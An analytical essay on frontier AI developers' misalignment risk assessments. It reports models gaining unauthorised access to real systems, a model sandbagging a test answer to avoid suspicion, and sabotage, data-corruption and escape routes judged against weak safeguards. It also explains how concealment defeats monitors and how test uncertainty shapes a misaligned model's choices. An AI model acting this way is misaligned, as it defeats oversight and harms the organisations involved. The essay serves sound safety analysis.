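Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. Over a million tasks, it makes 100 attempts, and one succeeds. A newer model attempts harm half as often, but each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and people trust it with four million tasks. It makes 200 attempts, and ten succeed.

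The claim is therefore coherent, and the increase in risk comes partly from people's decisions. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview broader access and less frequent human attention because it seemed so reliable. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists three conditions under which a model could carry out actions that substantially raise the odds of a later catastrophe:

- People rely on it heavily.
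- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has at least a moderate ability to act independently towards goals and to hide what it is doing.

A model's good behaviour encourages people to create the first two conditions. A company could limit this effect by keeping the model's access the same after its behaviour improved, but it would then lose part of the benefit of a better model.

### How much rests on goals and how much on safeguards

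For each of six ways Mythos Preview might contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic lists reasons for reassurance and rates them weak or moderate.

| What the model might do | Evidence that it wouldn't | Other reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose | Moderate | People check its work (moderate); monitoring (weak); training rewards good work on similar tasks (weak) |
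| Sabotage selected safety research | Moderate | Monitoring (moderate); people check its work (weak) |
| Plant weaknesses in code | Moderate | Monitoring (moderate); other security measures (moderate) |
| Corrupt the training data of future models | Moderate | Data checks and monitoring (weak); better checks in future (weak) |
| Escape and operate by itself | Moderate | An escape would do limited harm (moderate); monitoring (weak); security (weak) |
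| Run unmonitored inside the company | Weak evidence that it wouldn't start; moderate evidence that it wouldn't use this to do harm | Monitoring (weak); checks on computer use (weak) |

No single reason is strong. For corrupting training data and running unmonitored, the only moderate reasons concern the model's goals, so the safeguards would offer little reassurance if Anthropic had misjudged those goals. Several weak safeguards can still protect well if they fail independently. For example, five that each stop 40 percent of attempts would together stop about 92 percent. But many of the safeguards in the table depend on the model being bad at concealment, so a model that was good at it might get past all of those.

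The judgement also applies only to a particular use of the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly ties a safety case to a given context. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with stricter safeguards on the public version. These extra safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, and would do little to stop the model from sabotaging research inside Anthropic.

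### From "very low" to "low"

For most of a year, Anthropic described the risk from its models' misalignment as very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged it very low but "not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic reached nearly the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, on the grounds that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and wasn't deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. It also rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for earlier models.

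Later assessments relied partly on comparison with other models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave a very low rating to the model, which did not advance the company's most capable range. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model had no new worrying tendencies and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had a very low rating. Comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to each later assessment that depends on it.

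In August Anthropic raised its rating to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, and that it had changed the rating to reflect uncertainty. The company had therefore become less sure of its assessment, but had not concluded that its models' goals were worse. This was reasonable, because unexpected incidents should reduce confidence in the methods that failed to predict them.

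The rating remained "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September. Readers can't tell how large the change from "very low" was, because Anthropic states these judgements in words instead of probabilities. The two ratings are also easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the main text.

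Axios also reports that Anthropic has no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse and the model's mistakes, but it doesn't block the six routes in the table, which all involve the model's use inside Anthropic.

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings for hacking also measure capability alone, so a model with perfectly good goals could be rated "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might circumvent oversight. Which internal cases OpenAI includes matters a great deal, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.

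### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic tried to measure this by suppressing the internal activity associated with Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. The model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

This is some evidence that the model wasn't hiding a desire for power during tests, but researchers haven't shown that the method would reliably expose a model that was. They also didn't use it in their most realistic audits. In one capability test, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers to choose from and submitted a worse one to attract less suspicion.

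Anthropic's main protection is to monitor real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But ordinary work contains few extreme situations, and it can't include the one that matters most, in which a model could actually seize power. Developers therefore still face Carlsmith's problem of generalising without room for mistakes.

Uncertainty about tests can also make a misaligned model more cautious. If a system acts only when it estimates its chance of success is above 70 percent, it won't act on an opportunity that it thinks has a 40 percent chance of being a test, because its chance of success is then at most 60 percent. A model that could reliably distinguish tests from real opportunities would lose this reason for caution.

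### Developers that assess themselves

Anthropic sells the models it assesses, so it has a commercial reason to find them safe, but it has also published unflattering findings. It disclosed that a technical error had exposed Mythos Preview's private reasoning to the scoring process in about 8 percent of training episodes. The error could have taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, although the company doesn't know whether it did. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't known how risky the model was when the company first deployed it internally.

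In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming it hadn't silently left out the worst problems. Outsiders can't easily check that assumption because Anthropic removes some material from the public versions of its risk reports. The company says some external reviewers will see the full text of the Mythos Preview report and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

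Anthropic also uses its own models to check its work. In April, a version of Opus 4.6 reviewed proposed changes to the company's code, and the September card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Models can check far more material than people could read, but models with similar training may miss the same problems.

Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the review begins. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic ran an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search should have included but had missed. They contained a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.
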